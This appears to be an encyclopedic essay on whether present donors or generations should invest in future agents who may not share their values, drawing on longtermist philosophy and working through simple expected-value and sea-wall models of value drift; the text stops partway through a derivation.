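# Investing in the capacities of future agents who may not share our values

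## What does it mean to invest in the capacities of future agents?

Investing in the capacities of future agents means using resources now so that people who make decisions later can achieve more of their aims. Parents do this when they pay school fees, as do states when they build universities. Philosophers and economists who write about it are mostly concerned with longer timescales. A charity or a generation that wants the coming centuries to go well must decide how much to do itself and how much to leave to its successors. Those successors will probably know more, but they may also want different things, which makes the investment hard to value.

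A donor with a million dollars who wants to reduce suffering from disease could pay for a vaccination programme this year. She could instead endow a fellowship that trains people in medicine and economics, and let the graduates choose, thirty years from now, which projects to fund. If she endows the fellowship, she gives up choosing the project herself, and she may be dead by the time the graduates choose.

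The donor is the investor, meaning the present person, group or generation that spends resources to build someone else's later capacity. The graduates are her successors, the people who will hold that capacity and decide how to use it. A successor need not be a stranger. When someone saves for old age, the successor is her own later self, and when a government invests, the successor is the next government.

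Capacity is whatever lets a successor achieve more of its aims. It consists of information, which helps the successor better judge what will serve those aims, and power, which lets it change outcomes. The graduates' training in statistics is information, while the money they will control and the posts they will hold in health ministries are power. Many investments supply both, but the proportion varies, and it matters. The essayist Brian Tomasik, in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013), considers technologies safer if they advance wisdom faster than power.

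Deferral means leaving a decision or a resource to successors. It usually accompanies investment, but either can occur alone. A foundation whose deed permanently fixes which disease it may treat gives its later trustees money but almost no say in how to spend it. A parliament that postpones a decision about nuclear waste and funds no research in the meantime defers without investing.

### Forms of investment

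The simplest form of investment is saving, in which an investor puts money into a fund that grows until somebody spends it. When the money is charitable, this is called patient philanthropy. Saving gives future agents more power but hardly any more information, while education and recruitment add both. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) counts as investment both money saved and time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists, meaning people who try to do good without favouring anyone.

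Research mostly adds information. Tomasik imagines Socrates trying to find out whether the Higgs boson exists. Socrates could have made no progress on it himself, but he could have encouraged people to think about intellectual matters in general, and the answer would have come eventually.

Institutions and economic growth can increase the capacities of whole societies. In *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) note that "inclusive" governments seem to go together with faster growth over many generations and a lower probability of war. They also cite a more than twentyfold rise in output per person in Western countries over the past two hundred years. An average citizen of those countries today therefore has resources that an average citizen in 1820 lacked, whatever either would have wanted to do with them.

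Human survival belongs on the list because every other form of investment depends on there being future people. Someone who lowers the risk of a deadly pandemic makes it more likely that those people will exist, without making their decisions for them.

*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) surveys a similar range of candidates, among them patient philanthropy, faster growth and indirect ways of reducing existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its prospects). It also includes improving moral values. Persuading the next generation to care about animals, for example, changes what that generation aims at, whereas investing in its capacities helps it achieve the aims it already has or will come to have.

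These forms of investment differ in how far the investor can choose the successor. A saver can name her heirs and a fellowship can select its students, but nobody can select who benefits from a century of economic growth. This may be one reason why people who agree on the general idea disagree about which investments to recommend. Tomasik recommends cooperation, democracy, institutions for compromise and philosophical reflection. He deliberately leaves out economic growth and technology in general, because utilitarians who prioritize preventing suffering and those who hope for great happiness both doubt whether faster technology is good on balance.

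People sometimes confuse this distinction with the one between broad and narrow interventions. According to the reference entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead separates broad interventions, which rely on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects, from narrow ones, which aim at specific effects on the far future. Investment in capacity is often broad, but it can be narrow. A system for deflecting asteroids has a specific purpose, and if it works, successors will exist and can make up their own minds.

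### Information, values and ways of forming beliefs

Suppose the fellowship's graduates meet in thirty years and reject the vaccination programme the donor would have chosen. Their decision could have at least three explanations, which call for different reactions from her.

The graduates may have information that she lacked, such as a trial showing that the vaccine wears off after two years. She would have made the same choice as they did if she had seen the trial, so she got what she paid for and has no reason to complain.

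The graduates may have different values from the donor. Even if they agreed with the donor on exactly what each project would achieve, they could still prefer to spend the money on farm animals or the arts, and more evidence would not resolve that disagreement.

The graduates may also form their beliefs differently from the donor. Given the same trial results, the donor might conclude that the vaccine fails, while the graduates, who distrust trials and trust the judgement of experienced clinicians, conclude that it works. Both want fewer sick children, but they disagree about whether the vaccine will help. This is awkward for the donor, because graduates who know many more facts than she does might still, by her standards, draw worse conclusions from them.

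The three cases are hard to separate in practice because a moral view can look like either a value or a belief reached by argument. A successor who has abandoned the donor's morality, for example, may say that she has learned something. Distinguishing the cases is still useful because the usual argument for deferral starts from information alone.

### Expected value, option value and value drift

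The donor does not know what her successors will do, so she has to weigh possibilities. The standard way is to calculate the expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

An example from MacAskill fits the donor's choice. Suppose the right project does 1 unit of good and any other project does none. The donor thinks she has a 60% chance of picking the right one, so the expected value of choosing now is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. She thinks a particular later person has an 80% chance, so the expected value of letting that person choose is 0.8. She should pass the money on and be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of value to do so.

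Both percentages in this calculation are the donor's own, and so is the standard by which a project counts as right. MacAskill says the investor should ask whether later people will do better "by our own lights". He suggests thinking of these people as machines that convert resources into good outcomes, and admits that this is somewhat cold-hearted.

The available projects may also change, which can favour either waiting or spending now. If the donor's best project today is worth 1 unit, and a successor's best project is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5, then passing the money on has an expected value of 1.25 and she should do it. If the chance of the better project is only 10%, the expected value falls to 0.65, and MacAskill's advice is to spend the money now.

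Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. For example, a government may be deciding whether to flood a valley to make a reservoir, knowing that the flooding can't be undone. If a survey due in five years will show whether the region needs the water, the government can wait for the results and still choose either course. It must weigh the benefit of keeping that choice against five years without the reservoir.

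A single decision-maker whose aims stay fixed loses only time by waiting for the survey, since she can ignore it if it turns out to be useless. But suppose the government expects to lose an election before the survey is finished. If it waits, the valley will still be dry and the choice still open, but the choice will belong to a rival party that may want the valley for something else.

Value drift is a change over time in the values of a person, group or society, relative to the values it began with. The change may or may not be an improvement. For example, someone who comes to oppose a cruelty she once enjoyed has undergone value drift.

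The donor can include value drift in her calculation. Suppose she fears a one-in-four chance that the later person will spend the money on things she considers worthless. Her 0.8 then falls to 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is what she expected from acting herself, so she no longer has a reason to wait. But it is harsh to assume that a successor whose values have drifted will achieve nothing worthwhile with the money, and much of the dispute is about how harsh that assumption is.

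### "Punting" and "buck-passing"

The idea is older than the names for it, which are recent and informal. In October 2013, Tomasik used the phrase "punting to the future", from the American colloquialism for putting off a problem. He worried that nobody can trace all the effects of a charitable act, and that considering one more effect can change the verdict from good to bad. He therefore favored supporting things that seem helpful across many scenarios, and observed that this often means leaving the hard questions to generations better equipped to answer them.

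He illustrated the strategy with an altruist living in 1800 who knows almost nothing of modern economics, biology or probability theory. If the altruist bets on one concrete issue that will matter centuries later, he will almost certainly bet wrong. But he might have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection and cooperative institutions were worth promoting. Because this thought experiment relies on hindsight, it shows that the strategy makes sense, but not that anyone in 1800 could have carried it out well.

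Tomasik wrote that the biggest danger in punting is that the future "may not care about what we care about". He thought later agents would probably be intelligent, since selection pressure favours intelligence. He was less sure of their values, because present people might endorse, after reflection, only a tiny part of the enormous range of possible values. He did not want to tie the future to a moral view that might one day look silly, or to let its values change arbitrarily. So he asked for "more wisdom" in place of "more intelligence", and for present people to pass on their values at least in outline.

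MacAskill introduced the term "buck-passing" in September 2019, in the blog post that grew into his working paper on the hinge of history. He used it for strategies such as saving and movement-building, not for spending now on near-term threats to human survival. A commenter asked him to keep Tomasik's older label. Both terms faintly suggest shirking, which is a little unfair to a donor who has given away a million dollars.

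In the working paper, MacAskill writes about investment instead. He argues that the present is probably not the most influential time in history, and that this supports investing over trying to do good immediately. He seems to have become less confident since then. When 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, later interviewed him, it headed a chapter of the interview with the remark that he had been "wrong(ish)" on the subject.

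### The Global Priorities Institute's question

The most careful statement of the problem came from the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford, where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good with limited resources. The institute opened in 2018 and, according to its website, closed at the end of July 2025. An earlier version of its research agenda (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019) included a section on "intergenerational governance", and the expanded version of October 2020 contained the question in full.

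Greaves and colleagues begin section 1.5 of the 2020 agenda by observing that future generations can alter or undo many long-term plans. They then describe a social planner, the economist's imaginary decision-maker for a whole society, who faces an important and irreversible decision. The planner can preserve option value by waiting for better information. But if the delay spans generations, the planner may worry that the people who finally decide will have different values and preferences. Greaves and colleagues ask under what conditions the planner should leave irreversible decisions to better-informed future agents.

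The planner has much more reason to wait when a mistake would be irreversible. If later people could easily correct it, the planner could act today and let them fix it.

Greaves and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem, the economist's term for a situation where one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose aims may differ. A company's owners have the same problem with a hired manager, but they can watch the manager, tie pay to results, and dismiss him. A generation that has died can do none of this. Greaves and colleagues ask in the agenda whether any mechanism between generations could replace these controls. They also ask whether, if one generation makes a great effort, the next will treat it as a precedent or as an excuse to do less.

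The same section discusses an extreme case of deferral called the "long reflection", in which humanity would spend perhaps tens of thousands of years working out what is ultimately of value before taking any step as momentous as spreading to the stars. Elsewhere in the agenda, Greaves and colleagues ask whether option value gives even someone unsure that the future will be good a strong reason to prevent human extinction. They also ask how likely later decision-makers are to use the resources within humanity's reach in a way that would make people today willing to defer to them.

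Researchers kept working on the problem under MacAskill's label for a while. In its review of the year to late 2021, the Global Priorities Institute listed a working group on "buck-passing and option value" and new research on how possible value drift affects reasoning about option value.

Separate agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology later replaced the joint one. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) poses the question more loosely. It states that future agents will differ from present people in information, abilities, preferences, values and moral views, and asks how far present people should defer to those agents' views, preserve option value, or hope for moral progress. It also asks whether there are strong reasons to prefer that humanity continue rather than be replaced by non-human life or digital minds.

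The 2024 statement leaves out the planner and the irreversible decision. It also drops the 2020 assumption that successors would be "better-informed", and describes their information only as "different". The 2020 statement raised doubts only about their values. Neither statement mentions that successors might reason differently from the same evidence.

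## Why is such investment argued to have large positive expected value?

The case for investing in successors is strongest when they want what the investor wants. Suppose for now that the fellowship's graduates will fully share the donor's values, so she only has to ask whether they will use the money better than she would. There are four main arguments that they will: they will know more than she does, capacity multiplies, general abilities help with unforeseen problems, and wiser people may find out which goals are worth pursuing. Each argument has a premise that could be false even if everyone shares the same values.

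### Successors will know more

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to act on more evidence rather than less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts his example of a bet on a horse named Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and a great deal of other evidence. Both probabilities are correct under the theory Ayer was criticising, each relative to its own evidence. Everybody would rather bet using the second, but the theory gave no reason to prefer it.

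In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem about someone who must choose one of several acts, and who can either choose now or first make an observation without giving anything up. She always chooses the act with the highest expected value, and she revises her probabilities by the standard rules when she learns something. Under these assumptions, the expected value of observing first is never lower than that of choosing now, and it is strictly higher unless one act would come out best whatever she observed.

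For example, suppose a donor can fund either a vaccination programme or a clinic. The vaccination programme would do 10 units of good if the vaccine's protection lasts and none if it wears off, and she thinks these equally likely. The clinic would do 4 units of good either way. If she chooses now, she picks vaccination, which has an expected value of 5.

Now suppose she can first see the result of a free trial that gives the right answer 80% of the time. A favourable result raises the expected value of vaccination to 8. An unfavourable one lowers it to 2, so she builds the clinic instead. The table multiplies each figure by the probability of the result.

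| | Favourable result (probability 0.5) | Unfavourable result (probability 0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 5 |
| Clinic | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 4 |
| Better option in each column | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Choosing now means picking a row and accepting its total. Choosing after the trial means taking the larger figure in each column, which gives 6, so the trial is worth 1 unit. The general proof is hardly longer. If f(j, k) is the entry for act j and result k, then

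Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k),

because the largest entry in a column is at least as large as the entry that any single row has there.

If the trial were right only 55% of the time, vaccination would still be worth 4.5 after an unfavourable result, which is more than the clinic. The donor would vaccinate whatever the result, so the trial would be worth nothing to her, because extra knowledge is valuable only where it could change a decision.

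Torsell shows that, before Good, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, describes a companion theorem about beliefs instead of decisions, which Graham Oddie proved in 1997. According to the theorem, gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's beliefs and very often raises it.

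Both results concern expected value, so the choice can still turn out badly. One time in ten, the donor's trial will wrongly report that a lasting vaccine wears off, and she will build a clinic worth 4 when she could have had 10. Good's proof also relies on assumptions about the chooser and the observation. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* opens with the complaint that his conclusion is false as people usually state it, then examines what the proof presupposes. For instance, the observation must use no resources and do no harm, but children go unvaccinated during a five-year trial. Observing also must not change how well the options turn out, as it would if news of the trial frightened parents away from the vaccine. Pettigrew notes that the result is different for people who follow a rule other than maximising expected value.

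The theorem is about one person who learns something. To apply it to the fellowship, the donor has to replace her later self with the graduates, as MacAskill does when he compares a 60% chance of choosing well with an 80% chance. If the graduates value outcomes as she does and draw the same conclusions from the trial as she would, they will make the choice she would have made, and the gain of 1 unit still applies. She has to assume that they will know more than she does about something relevant to the decision.

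MacAskill finds this plausible for the long term. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape humanity's entire future but could not have known it, and so could do very little expected good with that chance. Later people may similarly do more good than people today, even with worse opportunities, because their scientific and moral knowledge is much better.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, apply the same reasoning to whole societies. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that no project now available does more expected good for the far future than the best charities do for people today, but that research would probably find one that does. A society could then do best by funding the research, provided that later governments or philanthropists took the results into account.

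### Capacity multiplies

Information and power make each other more valuable. The trial in the example is worth 1 unit to a donor who can fund one programme. A health ministry that can fund a thousand programmes with the same vaccine gains 1,000 units from the same trial, because one finding can inform all of them. Some forms of capacity also produce more of themselves. Savings earn compound returns, and well-trained people can train others.

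The premise here is that early gains lead to further gains instead of fading or hitting a ceiling. This is easier to believe over decades than over the very long term, as the debate about economic growth shows. Greaves and Tarsney discuss an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen that faster growth today could make people at every future time better off than they would otherwise have been. If civilisation lasts for millions of years, the total benefit would be enormous.

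Skeptics doubt that faster growth has large long-run value. Beyond a certain point, extra wealth seems to add little to a person's welfare, and the Earth can sustain only so many people. If total welfare will eventually level off, faster growth means reaching that level sooner, but doesn't raise it.

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a million years left and will spend nearly all of them at a ceiling of 1 unit of welfare a year. Growth that brings every later stage forward by ten years adds at most 10 units to the total, while lowering the risk of extinction this century by one percentage point adds about 10,000.

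Greaves and Tarsney allow one exception. Because the universe is expanding, the number of galaxies humanity could ever reach falls every year, so a civilisation that began settling space sooner might have a higher ceiling. This is a much more speculative reason to want growth than the usual ones.

### General abilities and unforeseen problems

An investor who knows what problem her successors will face can prepare for it, but usually she doesn't know. Suppose a future government will face one of ten equally likely emergencies, and she can either completely solve one of them in advance or improve the government's handling of all ten by a fifth. The specific preparation has a one-in-ten chance of being useful, so its expected value is a tenth of the value of solving the emergency, while the general improvement is worth a fifth. If she could narrow the list to three, the specific preparation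 would be better.

Milan Griffes (2018), in *Doing good while clueless*, makes this argument for civilisation as a whole. He compares it to a spacecraft whose crew wants to find a star system to settle but has no complete map. He calls what the crew needs for a successful journey "steering capacity" and divides it into five parts. Intent is a clear idea of what they are looking for. Coordination is the ability to agree on where to go. Wisdom is the ability to recognise a promising system, or a threat, when they meet one. Capability is a ship powerful enough to get there, and predictive power is the ability to see obstacles far enough ahead to avoid them.

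Wisdom and predictive power are kinds of information. Capability is power, and coordination mostly is too. Intent is neither, because it concerns what the crew wants, not how well they can get it.

One commenter on the essay doubted that wisdom and predictive power were distinct. Griffes replied that by predictive power he meant seeing what is coming, and by wisdom judging whether it is good or bad, but he conceded that nobody could separate the parts cleanly. The same commenter asked whether the parts should be multiplied together. If they should, investing in future agents' power would do little for agents with almost no wisdom.

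Griffes concludes that people should prioritise understanding what matters, improving governance and forecasting, reducing existential risk, and increasing the number of well-intentioned, highly capable people, who can deal with problems that nobody alive now has thought of. He is less enthusiastic about projects whose main benefits are immediate. To meet his standard, the donor's vaccination programme would have to make society more stable or better at cooperating, and protecting children would not be enough. Another commenter objected that some problems are urgent, and that acting is sometimes the best way to gather information.

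Greaves and Tarsney describe how improving general abilities could reduce existential risk. Better education would produce voters who demand better policies on climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. It would also enlarge the pool of scientists, engineers and officials, some of whom would manage those dangers. Better collective foresight would reveal risks earlier and more clearly. To improve it, Greaves and Tarsney suggest training more professional forecasters, organising their work better and using their forecasts.

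Many of these aims have obvious present benefits, so governments and foundations already spend heavily on them. An extra million dollars for education may therefore achieve little. But Greaves and Tarsney think long-term forecasting is quite neglected and many health systems in the developing world have far too few resources.

The argument assumes that general abilities help with most problems without creating worse ones. Economic growth is a hard case for this assumption. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth lowers existential risk by shortening the "time of perils", when humanity has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. If the danger each year is high but temporary, getting through those years faster reduces the total risk.

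Greaves and Tarsney answer that his analysis considers only one factor. Their counterexample involves artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Suppose the risk from such machines depends on the values of the governments and companies that are dominant when the machines are first built, and that those values tend to improve with time. Faster growth would then raise the risk, because the machines would arrive earlier, when those values were worse. Greaves and Tarsney conclude that it is unclear whether faster growth raises or lowers existential risk on balance.

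### Finding out what is valuable

The donor may be wrong about ends as well as means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, thinks people today may not know what would count as a great success for humanity, and may not even be able to imagine it. If so, he argues, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it. He thinks the best way to make a valuable future more likely is plausibly to ensure that later people have "great powers and a propensity to use them wisely".

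He spells this out as four conditions. Humanity should come to have far more intelligence, knowledge and sound judgement, be far better at solving problems of global coordination, and have far greater technology and resources, all without its values becoming corrupted, and with them improved if possible. Coordination and technology give people more options, knowledge helps them understand where each option leads, and sound values make them more likely to want the good ones.

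These conditions overlap considerably with steering capacity. The commenter who questioned Griffes about his distinctions thought he had added only intent to Bostrom's technology, insight and coordination. Someone else pointed out that Bostrom's fourth condition already separates good values from insight.

The argument depends on future agents using their "great powers" well, as well as having them. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity attains mature technology but permanently fails to put it to good use. One of his examples is a rich and capable civilisation of machines without consciousness, in which there would arguably be nobody to enjoy the wealth. He also imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed best but was dismally flawed. More power would not help them,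 since the genie already grants any wish.

The order in which people acquire technology, coordination and insight matters too. If someone discovers an easy way to cause enormous destruction before anyone has a defence, civilisation may not last, because a large population will always include a few people willing to use it. Bostrom says the atomic bomb could have been such a discovery if it had not required a rare and expensive material. He therefore denies that more technology, coordination or insight is always good. An investor who accepts his argument cannot assume that everything that makes successors more capable is worth funding.

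The premise is that wiser people would get closer to the truth about value, or at least to views the investor would accept after the same reflection, and would then act on them. On this premise, successors who share her values must share her wish to find out what is valuable, but they need not keep her present list of good things, which may be mistaken.

### Multiplying by the size of the future

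The gain from any one of these improvements may be small, but the total is large because of the number of people it could affect. *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* treats the value of humanity's future as its average value over time multiplied by its duration. An investment can therefore raise this value by making later lives better or by making it more likely that later lives exist.

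Bostrom gives a conservative calculation. If the Earth remains habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time, 10¹⁶ people could live lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (one in a hundred million) is then worth 100 million lives in expectation.

Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number of future beings. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth, lasts about a million years like a typical mammal species, and has ten billion lives a century. Their main estimate, 10²⁴, allows for space settlement and digital minds. Pessimism about survival lowers such estimates relatively little. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the estimate, while a 1% chance of a trillion lives a century for 100 million years makes the lowest estimate a hundred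 times larger.

They apply these estimates to stronger health systems, a form of capacity because whoever runs them can use them to detect and contain diseases nobody has yet identified. They put the risk of human extinction from a pandemic in the next hundred years at about 1 in 22,000, and assume that $250 billion would reduce that risk by 1%. On the lowest estimate of future population, each $100 then saves 0.02 lives in expectation. On the middle estimate of 10¹⁸ it saves 200, and on the main estimate 200 million. The same $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves 0.025 lives in the near future.

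Health systems come out slightly behind bednets on one estimate and vastly ahead on another. The risk figure, which comes from a 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, is also very uncertain. Their three methods gave results from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, and Greaves and MacAskill averaged only the two lower estimates. Even so, the comparison depends much more on how many people one expects to live than on medicine. Greaves and MacAskill say they sympathise with readers who don't want the case to depend on tiny chances of vast populations.

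The same calculation applies to better decisions. Suppose a research programme has a one-in-a-million chance of causing successors to choose well instead of badly, and their choice determines whether the future contains 10¹⁴ good lives or none. The programme is then worth 100 million good lives in expectation.

A choice of that kind must have lasting effects. Greaves and MacAskill discuss the worry that an action's expected influence fades within a few generations. They reply that the world can enter "persistent states", which tend to continue for an extremely long time once they begin. Extinction is the clearest case. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* mentions another, in which humanity's values become locked in at some stage, so improving them beforehand might guide people for millions of years. But Greaves and Tarsney see no clear mechanism by which better values and institutions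 would persist as reliably as extinction does. The 10¹⁴ adds nothing to the case for a programme that improves government for fifty years and then leaves no trace, though such a programme may still be well worth funding. And even lasting effects count in favour of an investment only if someone can tell beforehand that they will be good, and critics deny that anyone can.

Beckstead (2013) argues in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* that what matters most in expectation is the general path our descendants take over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. If he is right, even a slight improvement in the people who choose that path is worth a great deal.

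### The assumption the arguments share

All four arguments assume that successors will use their capacity for ends the investor values. Good's proof uses the same values to determine which act the informed person picks and to evaluate the result. If the graduates' values differ from the donor's, they will pick the acts that are best by their own values, and the theorem no longer guarantees the donor anything.

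Proponents of the other arguments tend to mention the assumption briefly. Greaves and Tarsney say that anyone who leaves money to the future must trust later managers to spend it wisely and with suitably altruistic motives. Griffes wants more capable people, provided they are "well-intentioned", and Bostrom requires values that have not become corrupted. Greaves and MacAskill accept that a public fund for the far future would face some risk each year that a government with other aims would spend it badly. They think a constitutional mandate could reduce the risk and investment returns could make up for the rest. Multiplying by the size of the future increases the harm from misused capacity as much as the good, so it does not make the assumption any safer.

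## What happens to the argument when successors want different things?

If the fellowship's graduates do not share the donor's values, whether she should still invest in them depends on how much their aims differ from hers, and in what way.

Two small models illustrate this. Both use the investor's own values as the standard for every outcome, although other standards are possible. Both also assume that her successors would draw the same conclusions as she would from the same evidence, so they differ from her only in what they want. The numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

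### Indifferent and opposed successors

The donor can spend her money now and do 1 unit of good, or she can invest it until it has grown by a factor G. Her successors will then control G units of resources. With probability a they share her aims and do 1 unit of good with each unit they spend. With probability i they are indifferent to her aims and spend everything on things she considers worthless, which for this donor might be opera houses. With probability o they are opposed, and each unit they spend does 1 unit of harm. They might use their medical training to develop biological weapons, for instance. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the expected value of investing is

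G × (a × 1 + i × 0 + o × (−1)) = G(a − o).

Suppose G is 5. If a is 0.5 and o is 0.1, investing is worth 5 × 0.4 = 2, twice as much as spending now. If a is 0.3 and o is 0.35, investing is worth 5 × (−0.05) = −0.25, which is worse than destroying the money. A larger G increases both gains and losses, so if G were 50, the two values would be 20 and −2.5.

Investing beats spending now when a − o is greater than 1/G. If G is 5, the donor's successors must be more than 20 percentage points more likely to share her aims than to oppose them. Faster growth lowers this threshold, so it can change which option is better in a close case. If a is 0.3 and o is 0.15, investing is worth 0.75 times as much as spending now when G is 5, but 1.5 times as much when G is 10. If o is larger than a, no amount of growth makes investing better than spending now.

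In the losing example, the donor has a 30% chance of like-minded successors. If the other 70% were all indifference, investing would be worth 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, and she should invest even though her successors would probably waste the money. So she needs to know whether successors who disagree with her would be indifferent or do harm, as well as how likely they are to disagree. The earlier calculation, in which value drift lowered 0.8 to 0.6, assumed that successors who had drifted would be indifferent. If they instead did as much harm as like-minded successors did good, the figure would be 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.4, which is clearly worse than the 0.6 the donor expected from acting herself.

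Indifferent people can still do harm. If the donor cares about farm animals, successors who merely want cheap meat bear the animals no ill will, but they may pay for a great deal of suffering. They can also do good by accident, as when people who care only about their own health fund a cure that everyone can use. Let s be the good or harm that an indifferent successor does with each unit, and h the harm that an opposed one does. The value of investing becomes

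G(a + si − ho).

In the favourable example, i was 0.4. If s is −0.5, the value falls from 2 to 5 × (0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 1, and the donor gains nothing by investing.

There is also no reason for h to equal 1. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* points out that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. Suppose the donor's successors have a 50% chance of sharing her aims, a 48% chance of being harmlessly indifferent, and a 2% chance of being malevolent in this way and doing 20 units of harm with each unit they control. Investing is then worth 5 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.5, so the 2% chance of malevolent successors removes four-fifths of the value. The report looks for ways to reduce the influence of malevolent people, such as tests of malevolence that they cannot manipulate.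 An investor could use such tests to lower o without having to persuade anyone.

In their 2020 agenda, Greaves and colleagues ask the related question of whether people concerned with the long term should care more about avoiding the worst futures than about securing the best. One reason they give for this is that the worst futures may be worse than the best ones are good.

### How much disagreement can better information outweigh?

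The funding model sorts successors into three groups, but people can also disagree by degrees. A successor with slightly different aims may make up for the difference by knowing more. Suppose a planner must decide how high to build a town's sea wall. The right height depends on how far the sea will rise, which nobody knows yet. Let θ be the right height by the planner's values, measured in metres above or below her present best guess, with mean 0 and variance σ². Her loss is the square of the distance between the wall's height and θ, so a wall two metres out is four times as bad as a wall one metre out. If she builds now, she should build to her best guess, 0, and her expected loss is σ².

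Her successors will have watched the sea for longer. Suppose they learn a share k of the variance, leaving (1 − k)σ² unexplained. They also care more than she does about protecting coastal property, so they build b metres higher than she would on the same information. If m is the best estimate of θ after their measurements, they build at m + b, and the planner's expected loss is

E[(m + b − θ)²] = E[(m − θ)²] + b² = (1 − k)σ² + b².

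No other term appears because the errors in the estimate average to zero. The planner should defer when this expression is less than σ², which happens when b² is less than kσ². That is, the loss from the disagreement has to be smaller than the uncertainty her successors will remove.

Suppose that σ² = 4, so her best guess is typically off by about two metres, and that successors will resolve three-quarters of the variance. Her expected loss from deferring is then 1 + b², where b is how many metres too high they build by her standards. If they build one metre too high, the loss is 2, half of the 4 she expects from building now. At two metres the loss rises to 5, so she should build now. Deferring is better as long as the bias is below √3, or about 1.7 metres. Small disagreements matter little here, since a bias of half a metre adds only 0.25 to the loss.

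Now suppose the planner has no say in who decides. Her successors will build the wall whatever she does, and her only choice is whether to pay for tide gauges that will tell them how fast the sea is rising. The loss (1 − k)σ² + b² falls as k rises, however large b is. If b is 4, the planner's loss is 20 when her successors know nothing and 16 when they know everything. She would not choose to leave the decision to them, because her loss from building now is only 4. But if they are going to decide anyway, the gauges reduce her loss by 4, the same amount as if everyone agreed. Much of the future is like this, since people in 2300 will run their own governments whether or not anyone alive today would have chosen them.

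### When information does harm

This encouraging result depends on the disagreement staying the same whatever the successors learn. But people with different values often react differently to the same news. Suppose the successors aim at cθ instead of θ + b. If c is 1, they agree with the planner. If c is 0.5, they raise the wall by half a metre for every metre she would have raised it, perhaps because a higher wall spoils their view. If c is negative, they would rather let the coast return to salt marsh, so they lower the wall as the sea rises.

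They build at cm, and the planner's expected loss is

(1 − k)σ² + k(c − 1)²σ² = σ²[1 − kc(2 − c)].

Information reduces the loss only when c(2 − c) is positive, that is, when c is between 0 and 2. The table gives the loss for σ² = 4 when successors are fully informed. If they had no information, they would build at 0 and the loss would be 4 in every row.

| c | Response to news that the sea is rising | Loss with full information |
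|---|---|---|
| −1 | Lower the wall by as much as the planner would raise it | 16 |
| 0 | Do nothing | 4 |
| 0.5 | Raise it half as much as she would | 1 |
| 1 | Raise it as much as she would | 0 |
| 1.5 | Raise it half as much again | 1 |
| 2 | Raise it twice as much | 4 |
| 3 | Raise it three times as much | 16 |

Successors with c = 0 are indifferent, and telling them about the sea wastes money but does no harm. Those with c = −1 are opposed, and the planner should want them to stay uninformed. The successors in the last row share the planner's concern about flooding, but they overreact so badly that informing them does as much harm as informing her opponents.

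A more general formula explains the pattern. If successors build at some height x that averages 0, the planner's gain compared with leaving the wall at 0 is

2Cov(x, θ) − Var(x).

The covariance measures how closely their choices follow what she considers right, and the variance measures how widely their choices vary. Better-informed people adjust their choices more, which helps her only if the adjustments follow θ closely enough to outweigh the added variance.

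The planner's loss also depends on what successors learn about. Suppose they want to build at θ plus an adjustment for the tastes of tourists, which the planner thinks irrelevant. If these tastes have variance τ² and are independent of the sea, teaching successors a share k of what there is to know about both subjects changes her loss from σ² to σ² − k(σ² − τ²). Her loss rises if tastes vary more than the sea does. She should therefore fund tide gauges but not a survey of tourists.

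MichaelA and JustinShovelain (forum usernames) reach a similar view without equations in *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (2020), an essay written for the research group Convergence Analysis. They define benevolence as how well someone's values fit the goal of a better long-term future. They think that informing people is usually good above some threshold of benevolence and harmful below it, and that the threshold depends on the subject. For example, it may be safe to teach a purely self-interested army about global priorities, but not about biotechnology. In the sea-wall model, the army's c would lie between 0 and 2 for global priorities and outside that range for biotechnology.

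### How much power should successors have?

So far the successors could build whatever they wanted. Suppose now that they know θ exactly but may lack the means to act on it. A wall already stands at height 0, and with power p they can move its height a fraction p of the way to their target of θ + b. With p at 0 the wall stays as it is, and with p at 1 they get exactly what they want. The planner's expected loss is

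(1 − p)²σ² + p²b².

The first term is the cost of responding too little to the sea, and it falls as successors gain power. The second is the cost of their bias, which rises. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best level of power for the planner:

p = σ²/(σ² + b²).

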